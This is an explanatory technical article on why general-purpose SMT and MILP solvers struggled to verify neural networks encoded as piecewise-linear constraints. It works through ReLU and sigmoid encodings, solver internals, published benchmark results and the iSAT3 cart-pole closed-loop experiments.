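# Why general-purpose SMT and MILP solvers failed on piecewise-linear encodings of neural networks

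## What does it mean to hand a neural network to a general-purpose solver?

Neural network verification is the attempt to prove that a trained network behaves as its designers want on every input in some range, not just on the inputs they tested. One way to do this is to rewrite the network as a list of constraints and give the list to a general-purpose constraint solver. An SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver, such as Z3, Yices, MathSAT or CVC4, decides whether a Boolean combination of arithmetic constraints has a solution. A MILP (mixed-integer linear programming) solver, such as the commercial product Gurobi, handles linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers, usually with a quantity to maximise or minimise.

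Between about 2010 and 2017, several research groups translated trained neural networks into constraints and gave the constraints to general-purpose solvers. Most of their runs hit the time limit on networks that were small even by the standards of the time. Yet for a large class of networks the translation is exact, and the solvers can in principle settle any query it produces.

### Networks and phases

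A feed-forward network passes numbers through a sequence of layers, from an input layer through one or more hidden layers to an output layer, with no loops. Each neuron in a hidden layer takes a weighted sum of the values in the layer before it, adds a constant (its bias), and applies a fixed function to the result, its activation function. If $V_{i-1}$ is the list of values in one layer, the next layer is

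$$V_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_i V_{i-1} + B_i),$$

where training has fixed the weights $W_i$ and the biases $B_i$. The activation function in this formula is the ReLU, or rectified linear unit, $\max(0, x)$: it returns its input if the input is positive and zero otherwise. Older networks mostly used saturating activations, which flatten out for large positive and negative inputs. The two common ones are the sigmoid, $1/(1+e^{-x})$, whose values lie between 0 and 1, and the hyperbolic tangent, tanh, whose values lie between −1 and 1.

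The ReLU consists of two straight pieces, and the piece that a neuron is on is its phase. An active ReLU passes its input through unchanged, and an inactive one outputs zero. Fixing the phase of every hidden neuron reduces the network to a single linear function, which is easy to reason about. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, point out that convolution, average pooling and (after training) batch normalisation are linear, while max-pooling is piecewise linear like the ReLU. Linear constraints can therefore describe many ordinary image-recognition networks exactly.

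### The question put to the solver

A property of a network usually has the form "if the input satisfies this, the output satisfies that". Leofante, Narodytska and colleagues (2018), in *Automated Verification of Neural Networks*, a survey, write it as

$$\forall x\,\forall y\;\big(\mathit{pre}(x) \wedge y = \nu(x)\big) \Rightarrow \mathit{post}(y),$$

with $\nu$ for the network, $\mathit{pre}$ for the condition on its inputs and $\mathit{post}$ for the condition on its outputs. Solvers look for one solution; they do not run through all inputs. The user therefore negates the property and has the solver search for a violation: an $x$ that meets $\mathit{pre}(x)$ and whose output $y = \nu(x)$ breaks $\mathit{post}(y)$. The answer "satisfiable" means that a violating input exists, and the solver prints it. "Unsatisfiable" means that there is none, which proves the property for all the infinitely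 many inputs in the range.

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017), which introduced a specialised solver of the same name, provides an example. Its networks advise an unmanned aircraft about a nearby intruder, and one possible advisory is "clear of conflict". Property $\phi_1$ requires the score for "clear of conflict" to be at most 1500 when the intruder is far away and much slower than the aircraft. The query consists of the network, the input constraints (distance at least 55,947.691 feet, own speed at least 1,145 feet per second, intruder speed at most 60 feet per second) and the forbidden output, a score above 1500.

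Robustness can be checked the same way. Given an image that the network classifies correctly, the solver searches for a variant, with each pixel changed by at most $\epsilon$, on which some other class scores higher than the correct one. Since any other class will do, the query contains an "or" over those classes, which both kinds of solver can handle.

### One ReLU, written three ways

Linear inequalities alone cannot describe $y = \max(0, x)$. Their solutions form a convex set, so the midpoint of any two solutions is also a solution. The pairs $(-1, 0)$ and $(1, 1)$ lie on the graph of the ReLU, but their midpoint $(0, 0.5)$ does not. The encoding therefore needs an "or", and the three common encodings put it in different places.

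The most direct is a disjunction of the two phases:

$$(x \ge 0 \wedge y = x)\;\vee\;(x \le 0 \wedge y = 0).$$

Both cases hold at $x = 0$, which is harmless because both give $y = 0$. Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, writes this constraint as two implications, "if $x > 0$ then $y = x$" and "if $x \le 0$ then $y = 0$".

SMT solvers share a text format, SMT-LIB, which has an if-then-else construct and puts every operator before its arguments. In that format the whole ReLU takes one line, and this is the line that Katz and colleagues gave to all the SMT solvers they tested:

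```
(assert (= y (ite (>= x 0) x 0)))
```

It reads: $y$ equals $x$ if $x \ge 0$, and 0 otherwise.

MILP has no "or" and no "if". It does have variables that can only be 0 or 1, and a large constant $M$ lets such a variable switch a constraint off. The big-M encoding of a ReLU uses one 0/1 variable $a$:

$$y \ge 0,\qquad y \ge x,\qquad y \le M a,\qquad y \le x + M(1-a),\qquad a \in \{0, 1\}.$$

With $a = 1$, the third constraint becomes $y \le M$, which excludes nothing if $M$ is large, and the second and fourth together force $y = x$. With $a = 0$, the third constraint becomes $y \le 0$, which forces $y = 0$, and the fourth excludes nothing. The value of $a$ therefore indicates the neuron's phase. Katz and colleagues used two 0/1 variables per neuron that must add up to one, which has the same effect.

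Trying $x = 2$ and $x = -1$, with $M = 10$, shows that all three encodings admit the right pairs and no others.

| Encoding | $x = 2$ | $x = -1$ |
|---|---|---|
| Disjunction, active case | $y = 2$ | impossible, needs $x \ge 0$ |
| Disjunction, inactive case | impossible, needs $x \le 0$ | $y = 0$ |
| If-then-else | test true, $y = 2$ | test false, $y = 0$ |
| Big-M, $a = 1$ | $y \ge 2$ and $y \le 2$, so $y = 2$ | impossible, needs $y \ge 0$ and $y \le -1$ |
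| Big-M, $a = 0$ | impossible, needs $y \ge 2$ and $y \le 0$ | $y \ge 0$ and $y \le 0$, so $y = 0$ |

Unlike the other two encodings, big-M is correct only if $M$ is at least as large as the absolute value of any number that can reach the neuron. If $M = 1$ in the earlier example of $x = 2$, then $a = 1$ requires both $y \le 1$ and $y \ge 2$. Neither value of $a$ works, so the encoding excludes an input that the real network accepts. Tjeng and colleagues therefore start from proven bounds $l \le x \le u$ and replace the two occurrences of $M$ above with $-l$ and $u$. Katz and colleagues used one very large constant everywhere, which keeps the encoding correct but slows the solver, as discussed later.

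Many solvers now also accept indicator constraints of the form "if $a = 0$ then this linear constraint holds", which leave the choice of constant to the software. The tutorial *Constraint Learning by Optimizing over Trained Neural Networks* (2026) gives them as the alternative to explicit big-M constants. They are not obviously better, because formulations without explicit constants tend to give very hard instances, according to *ReLU Networks as Surrogate Models in Mixed-Integer Linear Programs* (2019).

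### A whole network

To encode a network, one encodes every neuron and adds equations that connect each neuron to the layer before. Katz and colleagues use a running example small enough to write out in full: one input, two hidden ReLUs, one output, no biases. The output always equals the input. Weights of 1 and −1 into the hidden layer, and again out of it, produce this behaviour:

$$h_1 = \max(0, x),\qquad h_2 = \max(0, -x),\qquad z = h_1 - h_2.$$

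For positive $x$ only $h_1$ is non-zero and $z = x$; for negative $x$ only $h_2$ is non-zero and $z = -(-x) = x$.

Suppose someone who has not noticed this wants to prove that inputs between −1 and 1 never push the output up to 1.5. The complete SMT query, with `p1` and `p2` for the values that arrive at the two ReLUs, is:

```
(set-logic QF_LRA)
(declare-const x Real)
(declare-const p1 Real)
(declare-const p2 Real)
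(declare-const h1 Real)
(declare-const h2 Real)
(declare-const z Real)
(assert (= p1 x))
(assert (= p2 (- x)))
(assert (= h1 (ite (>= p1 0) p1 0)))
(assert (= h2 (ite (>= p2 0) p2 0)))
(assert (= z (- h1 h2)))
(assert (>= x (- 1)))
(assert (<= x 1))
(assert (>= z 1.5))
(check-sat)
```

The first line names the kind of arithmetic: quantifier-free linear arithmetic over the real numbers. The last `assert` is the forbidden output. As a MILP with $M = 10$ the same problem becomes: maximise $z$ subject to

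$$
\begin{aligned}
&-1 \le x \le 1, \qquad z = h_1 - h_2, \qquad a_1, a_2 \in \{0,1\},\\
&h_1 \ge 0,\quad h_1 \ge x,\quad h_1 \le 10a_1,\quad h_1 \le x + 10(1-a_1),\\
&h_2 \ge 0,\quad h_2 \ge -x,\quad h_2 \le 10a_2,\quad h_2 \le -x + 10(1-a_2).
\end{aligned}
$$

The property holds if the maximum is below 1.5. Both encodings stay manageable in size as networks grow. Albarghouthi notes that the formula grows in proportion to the number of neurons and connections, and the MILP needs one 0/1 variable per hidden neuron. A network with 300 ReLUs can be encoded in a text file of ordinary length.

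### What an SMT solver does with it

SMT solvers usually follow a design called DPLL(T), which splits the work between a SAT solver and a theory solver. The SAT solver handles "and", "or" and "not" over true/false variables. The theory solver handles arithmetic but cannot handle "or".

The procedure first replaces each distinct linear constraint in the formula with a true/false variable. The SAT solver then looks for truth values that satisfy the resulting Boolean formula. It alternates between guessing a value and propagating, which means filling in every value forced by the guesses so far. The theory solver translates the chosen truth values back into linear constraints and checks whether these can all hold together. If they can, the formula is satisfiable and the search ends. If they cannot, the theory solver returns a theory lemma, a clause that forbids the conflicting combination. The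 SAT solver adds this lemma to the formula and tries again. When no truth assignment is left, the formula is unsatisfiable. In practice, the theory solver also checks partial assignments, so it can detect conflicts early.

For linear real arithmetic, the theory solver is a version of the simplex method that Dutertre and de Moura published in 2006 in *A Fast Linear-Arithmetic Solver for DPLL(T)*. Their method represents each linear expression in the formula with its own slack variable. The equations that define these variables never change during the search. The SAT solver's choices change only the upper and lower bounds on single variables, so undoing a choice means restoring an old bound, which takes almost no computation.

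In the example, let $s_1 = h_1 - x$ and $s_2 = h_2 + x$. Then "$h_1$ is active" means $x \ge 0$ and $s_1 = 0$, and "$h_2$ is active" means $-x \ge 0$ (that is, $x \le 0$) and $s_2 = 0$. Suppose the SAT solver first makes both neurons active. Simplex keeps its equations in a table, each with one variable written in terms of others, and one row of that table now reads

$$z = 2x + s_1 - s_2.$$

All values start at 0, so $z = 0$, which is below its lower bound of 1.5. To raise $z$, simplex would have to raise $x$, raise $s_1$ or lower $s_2$. But $x$ is already at its upper bound of 0, and both slack variables must stay at 0, so the constraints conflict. The row implies that $z \ge 1.5$, $x \le 0$, $s_1 \le 0$ and $s_2 \ge 0$ cannot all be true. The theory lemma records this conflict and rules out $h_1$ and $h_2$ both being active. Dutertre and de Moura showed that such an explanation is minimal,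 meaning that removing any one of its constraints removes the conflict. Short explanations matter because a shorter clause forbids more combinations.

Next the SAT solver keeps $h_1$ active and makes $h_2$ inactive, so that $h_2 = 0$. The row is now $z = x + s_1 - h_2$, and this time $x$ can increase. Simplex performs a pivot, the basic step of the method, by rewriting the row as $x = z - s_1 + h_2$ and setting $z$ to 1.5. Now $z$ satisfies its bound, but $x$ becomes 1.5, which exceeds its upper bound of 1. Lowering $x$ would require lowering $z$, raising $s_1$ or lowering $h_2$, and each is already at the bound that prevents this. A second lemma rules out this combination also.

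Together, the two lemmas rule out $h_1$ being active, so the SAT solver sets it inactive by propagation. The output is then $z = x \le 0$ if $h_2$ is active and $z = 0$ if it is inactive. Both contradict $z \ge 1.5$, so no assignment is left and the solver prints `unsat`. The search had to rule out four combinations of phases for two neurons, and in the worst case this number doubles with each additional ReLU.

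If the forbidden output had been $z \ge 0.5$, the combination of $h_1$ active and $h_2$ inactive would have passed the check. The solver would have returned `sat` with $x = 0.5$, which anyone can run through the network to confirm.

*Simplex with Sum of Infeasibilities for SMT* (King, Barrett and Dutertre, 2013) describes this simplex procedure as the core of linear arithmetic in nearly every leading SMT solver, including CVC4, MathSAT, Yices and Z3. These solvers differ in heuristics and engineering, but because they share this procedure, their timeouts on the same network are not independent evidence.

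### What a MILP solver does with it

A MILP solver first drops the whole-number requirement, letting $a_1$ and $a_2$ take any value from 0 to 1, and solves the resulting linear program, called the relaxation. The relaxation allows every solution of the original problem and usually others, so its maximum is at least as high as the original maximum. If the relaxation's maximum is below 1.5, the property holds and the solver can stop.

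In the example, the relaxation's maximum is 5.5, which is above 1.5. Adding the two upper limits on $h_1$ gives $2h_1 \le x + 10 \le 11$, and the relaxation reaches $h_1 = z = 5.5$ at $x = 1$ and $a_1 = 0.55$. A real ReLU would return 1 on an input of 1, but the fractional $a_1$ leaves the neuron partly on and partly off. The solver therefore branches, making one copy of the problem with $a_1 = 0$ and another with $a_1 = 1$, and solves the relaxation of each. With $a_1 = 0$, $h_1$ is 0 and $z$ cannot exceed 0. With $a_1 = 1$, $h_1$ equals $x$ and $z$ cannot exceed 1. Both maxima are below 1.5, so the solver has proved the property after three linear programs, without branching on $a_2$.

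This procedure is called branch-and-bound. In a larger problem the branches form a tree, and the solver prunes it by not splitting any branch whose relaxed maximum is no better than the best genuine solution so far, or is below the threshold in the query. Solvers also add cutting planes, which are extra linear constraints that remove fractional solutions without removing any whole-number ones. How much the solver can prune depends on how closely the relaxation matches the original problem, and for a ReLU that depends heavily on $M$. With $M = 1$, the first relaxation would have returned a maximum of 1.

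A basic SMT solver has no counterpart to the relaxation. Its simplex procedure uses only the constraints whose truth values the SAT solver has assigned. A neuron whose phase is undecided therefore contributes no constraints, unless the encoding includes extra ones that hold in both phases.

### Why people expected this to work

The strongest attraction was exactness. Albarghouthi defines this as two properties: every real run of the network corresponds to a solution of the constraints, and every solution corresponds to a real run. A proof therefore covers every input, and a reported violation is never a false alarm. Methods that need less computation give up part of this exactness. Tjeng and colleagues call a verifier incomplete if it reasons about a region larger than the set of outputs the network can produce. Such a verifier may certify some inputs but has to leave others undecided. Attack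 algorithms search for bad inputs heuristically, so a failed attack doesn't prove that none exist. Tjeng and colleagues note that several defences seemed effective when published but were later defeated by a new class of attacks.

The second attraction was that the tools already existed. Leofante and colleagues describe automated reasoning tools as applicable to networks "out of the box", and Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer (2023) note that any SMT solver with a theory solver for linear real arithmetic can in principle take these constraints. SMT-LIB also helped, because many solvers can read the same file. Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026) note that SMT-LIB queries are self-contained and have a fixed meaning, whereas the first version of VNN-LIB, the standard that specialised network verifiers use today, relies on a separate model file in a format whose meaning is defined informally and keeps changing.

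With a general-purpose solver, one can also try to prove any property that combines linear inequalities over inputs and outputs with "and" and "or", without writing a new algorithm for it. Katz and colleagues checked ten properties of their aircraft networks, including that the network never advises a strong turn when the vertical separation is large. Although SMT and MILP are equivalent for linear real arithmetic, Albarghouthi gives a reason to prefer SMT. SMT solvers can combine theories, so a single query could cover both a network and the ordinary code around it, such as a text parser.

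However, the encoding is exact only for real-number arithmetic and piecewise-linear activations. Networks run in floating point, and Albarghouthi cites work by Jia and Rinard showing that a network verified over the reals may not be robust at the level of bits. The sigmoid contains an exponential, and adding such functions to the theory makes satisfiability undecidable. The usual workaround is to enclose the curve in boxes. For inputs between 0 and 1, for example, the constraints allow any output between 0.5 and 0.73. Because the boxes contain the whole curve, an "unsatisfiable" result is still a proof, but a "satisfiable" one may be a false alarm that relies on points off the curve. Narrower boxes reduce the false alarms but add more cases per neuron.

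An exact solver is also not guaranteed to finish quickly. Katz and colleagues proved that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete, so every known method takes exponential time in the worst case. That alone was no reason to avoid SMT solvers, which handle large linear real arithmetic formulas from other fields even though satisfiability for such formulas is also NP-complete. Whether they could handle formulas from networks had to be tested by running them.

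## How did SMT solvers do on the first neural network benchmarks?

The first tests came from the University of Genoa and used sigmoid networks, not ReLU networks. A solver for linear arithmetic cannot represent a sigmoid, so *An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verification of Artificial Neural Networks* (Pulina and Tacchella, 2010) replaced the network with an abstraction, a looser description made only of linear constraints joined by "and" and "or". The abstraction allows everything the real network can do, so if the abstraction is safe, the network is too. *Leveraging Satisfiability Modulo Theory Solvers for Verification of Neural Networks* (Guidotti, Pandolfo and Pulina, 2023) reports that the 2010 experiments used a tool called NeVer, with HySAT as the solver, on a single small network.

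The property checked in 2010 was simple. Leofante and colleagues describe a network with several inputs and one output, where the output must stay between two limits as long as every input stays in its range. Their survey, which Pulina and Tacchella co-wrote, adds that the pair later also checked local versions of this property, which cover only one region of the inputs, and global sensitivity, which concerns how far the output can move when the input does. Sensitivity compares two runs of a network, so a direct encoding contains two copies of the network.

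After working on their own method, Pulina and Tacchella (2011) gave encodings of safety problems to the state-of-the-art solvers of the time in *Checking Safety of Neural Networks with SMT Solvers*. The paper cites CVC3, HySAT and MathSAT 4, along with the simplex procedure of Dutertre and de Moura. The encodings were so hard for the solvers that they limited which networks anyone could verify in practice.

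A year later, Pulina and Tacchella (2012) published a more extensive evaluation, *Challenging SMT Solvers to Verify Neural Networks*. The challenge in the title is meant for solver developers. SMT solvers were improving steadily from one annual competition to the next, and Pulina and Tacchella presented network verification as a promising new application that was also "an outstanding challenge for SMT solvers".

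The 2010 network probably had three hidden neurons, and those of 2012 had up to 20. Later papers give different sizes for these networks, mostly because they describe different papers. Katz and colleagues, citing the 2012 comparison, write that this line of work could handle at most 20 hidden nodes. For the 2010 paper, Guidotti and colleagues give three hidden neurons, while Ehlers (2017), in *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks*, gives 6 nodes. Three and six can both be right if Ehlers also counted inputs and outputs.

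### Cutting a sigmoid into pieces

A network of twenty neurons is tiny, but a sigmoid takes a linear solver much more work than a ReLU. The user has to divide the neuron's input range into many pieces and enclose the curve in a box on each one.

The sigmoid $\sigma$ rises everywhere, so on a piece from $a$ to $b$ its values lie between $\sigma(a)$ and $\sigma(b)$. Each piece then needs one constraint:

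$$a \le x < b \;\Rightarrow\; \sigma(a) \le y \le \sigma(b).$$

The user rounds $\sigma(a)$ down and $\sigma(b)$ up so that the box still contains the whole curve. For the piece from 0 to 0.5, the constraint in SMT-LIB is:

```
(assert (=> (and (<= 0 x) (< x 0.5))
            (and (<= 0.5 y) (<= y 0.6225))))
```

If $x$ always lies between −5 and 5, steps of 0.5 cover the curve with 20 boxes. A network of ten such neurons then has $20^{10}$, or about $10^{13}$, ways to assign a box to every neuron, while ten ReLUs have only $2^{10} = 1024$ combinations. A solver that tried all $10^{13}$ one by one, at a million per second, would need about four months.

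A small network shows how coarse pieces lead to false alarms. Take two sigmoid neurons that both receive $x$, and let the output be their difference:

$$h_1 = \sigma(x), \qquad h_2 = \sigma(x), \qquad z = h_1 - h_2.$$

The real output is always 0. The solver has to check whether $z$ can reach 0.1. With steps of 0.5, it can set $x = 0.2$, and the box for that piece allows any $y$ from 0.5 to 0.6225. The two neurons can take different values in the box, so the solver sets $h_1 = 0.62$ and $h_2 = 0.5$ and returns "satisfiable" with $z = 0.12$. With steps of 0.25, the tallest box is only 0.062 high, so the difference can't reach 0.1 and the solver proves the property.

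The same example shows why $20^{10}$ is an upper bound, not an estimate. Two neurons with 20 pieces each have 400 pairs of pieces, but only 20 of those pairs can occur because both neurons receive the same $x$. A solver can rule out many of the others with a few theory lemmas. How much work this saves depends on the network and the query.

| Step | Pieces per neuron | Height of the tallest box | Combinations for ten neurons |
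|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.231 | $10^{10}$ |
| 0.5 | 20 | 0.122 | $10^{13}$ |
| 0.25 | 40 | 0.062 | $10^{16}$ |
| 0.1 | 100 | 0.025 | $10^{20}$ |

Halving the step roughly halves the error in each neuron and multiplies the number of combinations for ten neurons by 1024. Larger networks have more neurons to combine and also need smaller steps, because the errors add up. If the output sums ten neurons with weights of 1 or −1, it can be wrong by up to about 1.2 with steps of 0.5. With 20 neurons, keeping the error at 1.2 takes 40 pieces per neuron, and the number of combinations rises from $10^{13}$ to $40^{20}$, about $10^{32}$.

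Flat boxes are not the only option, however. Linear constraints can slope, and a sloping strip follows the curve much more closely than a box. On a piece that does not cross $x = 0$, the sigmoid bends in only one direction, so it lies between the straight line through its two end points and the tangent at its midpoint. For a piece of width $w$, the gap between these two lines is at most

$$\frac{w^2}{8}\,\max|\sigma''| \approx 0.012\,w^2.$$

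The gap shrinks with the square of the width, so a few wide pieces can be accurate enough. Four pieces of width 2.5 keep the gap below 0.08, which is less than the 0.122 height of the tallest of 20 boxes. Ten neurons with four pieces each have $4^{10}$ combinations, or about a million, compared with about ten trillion for 20 boxes each. The number of cases that a sigmoid network creates therefore depends heavily on how it is encoded.

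### Why the comparisons could not explain the failures

When several solvers struggle with the same formulas, the cause is probably not a bug or an unlucky heuristic in one of them. But because every solver receives the same encoding, comparing them cannot show whether they share a weakness, perhaps in their common simplex procedure, or whether the formulas would be hard for any solver.

Ehlers nevertheless cites the 2012 paper, together with Katz and colleagues, for the explanation that SMT solvers have to go through many combinations of phases before they reach an answer. This is plausible, and the arithmetic above supports it. But running times alone do not confirm it, because a solver can hit the time limit by checking a billion combinations quickly or a thousand slowly. Distinguishing these cases requires a count of the combinations checked, or an experiment that changes the encoding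 and keeps the solver.

### The same test in 2023

Guidotti and colleagues repeated the comparison more than ten years later, with newer solvers and with ReLU networks alongside the saturating ones. They trained their networks on 185 hours of sensor recordings from an electric motor. Each network predicts two temperatures and the torque from nine other measurements. The group used five architectures, from a single hidden layer of 16 neurons to a single hidden layer of 64, and trained ReLU, sigmoid and tanh versions of each.

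The property was robustness around a given input, meaning that if no input value changes by more than $\epsilon$, no output changes by $\delta$ or more. Three values of $\epsilon$ (0.001, 0.01 and 0.1) and two of $\delta$ (0.1 and 1) gave six queries per network and 90 in all. The solvers MathSAT, Z3, Yices2 and cvc5 (the successor of CVC4) ran with default settings and a limit of one hour per query.

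On the 30 ReLU queries the solvers did well. MathSAT and cvc5 each solved 29, and Z3 and Yices2 each solved 26. But half of these queries were easy. Whenever $\delta$ was 0.1, a violating input existed, and Z3 and Yices2 found one in less than 0.2 seconds every time. All the timeouts came with $\delta = 1$. There the answer was "unsatisfiable" wherever any solver finished, so the solver had to exclude every possible input instead of finding one bad one. The hardest group combined $\delta = 1$ with the widest input range, $\epsilon = 0.1$ (times in seconds):

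| Hidden neurons | MathSAT | cvc5 | Z3 | Yices2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 4.6 | 7.6 | timeout | 7.6 |
| 32 | 183 | 254 | timeout | timeout |
| 16 + 8 | 5.1 | 5.3 | 1.1 | 4.7 |
| 64 | 2,891 | 2,923 | timeout | timeout |
| 32 + 16 | timeout | timeout | timeout | timeout |

Network size affects solving time, but the number of neurons does not predict it well. All four solvers failed on the network with 48 neurons in two layers, while two of them finished the one with 64 neurons in a single layer. Guidotti and colleagues could not tell whether the number of layers or neurons matters more.

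The width of the input range had a much clearer effect. On the 64-neuron network with $\delta = 1$, MathSAT needed 0.07 seconds for $\epsilon = 0.001$, 8.4 seconds for $\epsilon = 0.01$ and 48 minutes for $\epsilon = 0.1$. All three runs used the same network. Since 64 ReLUs have $2^{64}$ combinations of phases, about $1.8 \times 10^{19}$, MathSAT must have excluded nearly all of them without checking them individually.

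Z3 timed out on the smallest network, even though three other solvers finished the same query in under eight seconds. The network's 16 ReLUs have 65,536 combinations of phases, and the property can be violated in six ways, since each of the three outputs can move up or down. That makes about 393,000 cases, which a solver could go through in an hour by checking only 110 per second. Z3 may have spent a long time on each check, or repeated work that a better search would have avoided, but its running time is not enough to tell which.

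The saturating networks were much harder. The group encoded sigmoid and tanh exactly, using the exponential function, rather than approximating them piecewise. Z3 and Yices2 do not support this function, so the group could test only MathSAT and cvc5. Of the 60 queries, cvc5 solved none and MathSAT solved seven, all on sigmoid networks. In the same year, *Verifying Neural Networks with Non-Linear SMT Solvers* (Guidotti, Pandolfo and Pulina, 2023) extended the experiments with non-linear solvers to computer vision.

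All seven of MathSAT's answers were "unsatisfiable", and all came with $\delta = 1$. It may have found no violations because a violation has to lie exactly on the curve, whereas bounds around the curve can be enough for a proof. A solver that computes with exact fractions cannot write down the value of $e^{-x}$, which is irrational for every fraction $x$ other than 0.

Even proofs could be slow on sigmoid networks. For the architecture with 32 neurons in one layer, with $\epsilon = 0.001$ and $\delta = 1$, MathSAT took 0.045 seconds on the ReLU network and almost 25 minutes on the sigmoid network. With $\epsilon = 0.01$, it still solved the ReLU query in about half a second but timed out on the sigmoid network.

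## Why did checking a controller in a closed loop defeat iSAT3?

The checks described so far cover a single run of a network. A controller runs many times a second, and each output changes the system that supplies its next input, an arrangement called a closed loop. An error that is harmless in one step can build up over the next hundred, so the proof must cover a whole sequence of steps.

In 2015, Scheibler, Winterer and colleagues tried to verify such a loop in *Towards Verification of Artificial Neural Networks*. They chose the cart-pole problem, a standard exercise in control theory, in which a cart must balance a pole hinged to its top by driving back and forth along a rail. The state consists of the cart's position and velocity and the pole's angle and angular velocity. Every 20 milliseconds, a sigmoid network with two hidden layers takes this state as input and sets the force on the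 cart.

The group used bounded model checking, which checks a system over a fixed number of time steps by writing out one copy of its equations per step. Each copy is called an unrolling, and its end state is the start state of the next. If the solver finds no way to reach a forbidden state, the system is proven safe for that many steps, but not for later ones.

Unlike a solver for linear arithmetic, the SMT solver iSAT3 accepts both the sigmoid and the sines and cosines in the cart-pole equations. It is a successor of HySAT, which Pulina and Tacchella used in 2010.

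### How iSAT3 narrows intervals

iSAT3 stores an interval for every variable and shrinks it by interval constraint propagation, which applies each constraint to the current intervals of the other variables. Constraints work in every direction. From $h = \sigma(x)$, limits on $x$ give limits on $h$, and limits on $h$ give limits on $x$.

The two-neuron network from the previous section illustrates the method. Both neurons compute $\sigma(x)$, and the output is their difference, $z = h_1 - h_2$, which is always 0. Suppose $x$ lies between −1 and 1 and the query is whether $z$ can reach 0.1. Since $\sigma(-1) = 0.269$ and $\sigma(1) = 0.731$, both neurons start with the interval $[0.269, 0.731]$. The output equation gives $h_1 = h_2 + z$, so $h_1$ must be at least $0.269 + 0.1 = 0.369$, which requires $x \ge -0.54$. Similarly, $h_2 = h_1 - z$ can be at most $0.731 - 0.1 = 0.631$, which requires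 $x \le 0.54$. The narrower interval for $x$ gives narrower intervals for both neurons, and the calculation repeats.

| Round | $h_1$ at least | $h_2$ at most | $x$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.269 | 0.731 | −1 to 1 |
| 1 | 0.369 | 0.631 | −0.54 to 0.54 |
| 2 | 0.469 | 0.531 | −0.12 to 0.12 |
| 3 | 0.569 | 0.431 | empty |

In round 3, $x$ would have to be at least 0.28 and at most −0.28, which is impossible, so the property holds. This proof needs no case splits and none of the narrow boxes around the curve that a linear solver needed to prove the same thing.

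Propagation often stops before any interval is empty. iSAT3 then splits the interval of one variable and continues with one part. It handles this choice like a decision in a SAT solver and learns a clause from every conflict. It does not split intervals below a minimum width, so it sometimes ends with a "candidate solution", a small box in which each constraint has a solution but there may be no solution common to all of them. An "unsatisfiable" answer is still a proof, because iSAT3 rounds every lower bound down and every upper bound up.

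### Turning the physics into constraints

iSAT3 does not accept differential equations, so Scheibler and colleagues started from the C++ simulation that had served to train the network. It divides each 20-millisecond step into ten iterations of a Runge-Kutta method, a standard way to approximate motion from accelerations. Every iteration calculates the accelerations four times, at slightly different states, and averages the results. iSAT3 does not support loops either, so the group wrote out all ten iterations. The result was an instance with over 400 constraints.

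Most of these constraints describe the cart and the pole. The published algorithm has 36 assignments per iteration, or 360 per time step, not counting the network. iSAT3 then breaks each constraint into primitive constraints with a single operation each and adds an auxiliary variable for every intermediate result.

The group tested two properties, with limits of 900 seconds and 8000 MB per run. The simple property concerns which states the system can reach from a given range of starting states, so the solver mostly reasons forwards, from inputs to outputs. The complex property concerns whether the system can reach a particular set of states, which requires a lot of backward reasoning. iSAT3 solved the simple property for up to three steps and the complex one for up to two. Those steps cover 60 and 40 milliseconds of simulated time, far less than a pole takes to fall over.

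### Where the time went

Scheibler and colleagues attribute part of the problem to bounds that iSAT3 discards. Propagation can continue almost indefinitely in tiny steps. If the query above had asked for $z \ge 0.01$, each round would have moved the bounds on the neurons by only 0.01, and the proof would have taken 24 rounds instead of three. To avoid such long sequences, iSAT3 discards a new bound if it improves too little on the old one. The interval then stays wider than necessary, which can cause conflicts and further splits later. A lower threshold would keep more bounds, but iSAT3 represents every bound by a literal in its SAT solver, and the group found that the extra bounds would add millions of literals.

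The solver also repeats work because of the order in which it processes variables. It keeps a queue of variables whose intervals have changed and re-examines every constraint that contains them. Scheibler and colleagues illustrate this with two constraints, $h_1 = x + h_2$ and $h_2 = x^2$. Suppose $x$ lies between 0 and 4, so $h_2$ lies between 0 and 16. The solver then halves the interval of $x$ to $[0, 2]$. If it examines the first constraint first, it combines the new $x$ with the old $h_2$ and gets $h_1 \le 18$. The second constraint then gives $h_2 \le 4$, and the solver has to return to the first to get $h_1 \le 6$. If it had examined the second constraint first, it would have calculated $h_1$ only once.

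With two constraints, the solver wastes one calculation, but the cart-pole instances contain hundreds of constraints with this structure. Sorting the constraints from inputs to outputs does not solve the problem, because the solver also propagates in the other direction.

Backward reasoning has a separate difficulty, which the group attributes to the nested exponentials in the network. Weighted sums make it worse. Suppose a neuron adds up ten hidden values, each between 0 and 1, and the query requires a total of at least 5. The other nine values could add up to 9, so any one value must be at least $5 - 9 = -4$, which is weaker than the known bound of 0. Unless the required total exceeds 9, propagation can't tighten the bounds on individual neurons, and the solver has to split intervals. Backward reasoning worked well in the two-neuron example because each equation had so few terms.

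### Hiding the intermediate results

Only the four state variables and the force at each time step matter to the rest of the problem, so Scheibler and colleagues added five functions to iSAT3, one for each value. Each function carries out the whole calculation internally and returns an interval for the result. The intermediate values no longer appear as variables, so the solver cannot discard their bounds or process them in a bad order.

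| Property | Steps | Simulated time | Plain encoding | Dedicated functions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 1 | 20 ms | 2.1 s | 0.34 s |
| Simple | 2 | 40 ms | 95 s | 0.36 s |
| Simple | 3 | 60 ms | 660 s | 0.40 s |
| Simple | 4 | 80 ms | timeout | 0.43 s |
| Simple | 100 | 2 s | out of memory | 5.9 s |
| Simple | 500 | 10 s | out of memory | 75 s |
| Complex | 1 | 20 ms | 6.1 s | 0.41 s |
| Complex | 2 | 40 ms | 78 s | 0.48 s |
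| Complex | 3 | 60 ms | timeout | 0.98 s |
| Complex | 10 | 200 ms | timeout | 1.7 s |

For three steps of the simple property, the number of variables in the solver fell from 187,804 to 361, with the same network, physics and property in both runs. The property itself was therefore not hard to decide, and most of the 660 seconds was due to how iSAT3 propagated through small constraints. The experiment does not show how much each cause contributed, because the new functions removed the discarded bounds, the bad queue order and most of the variables at once.

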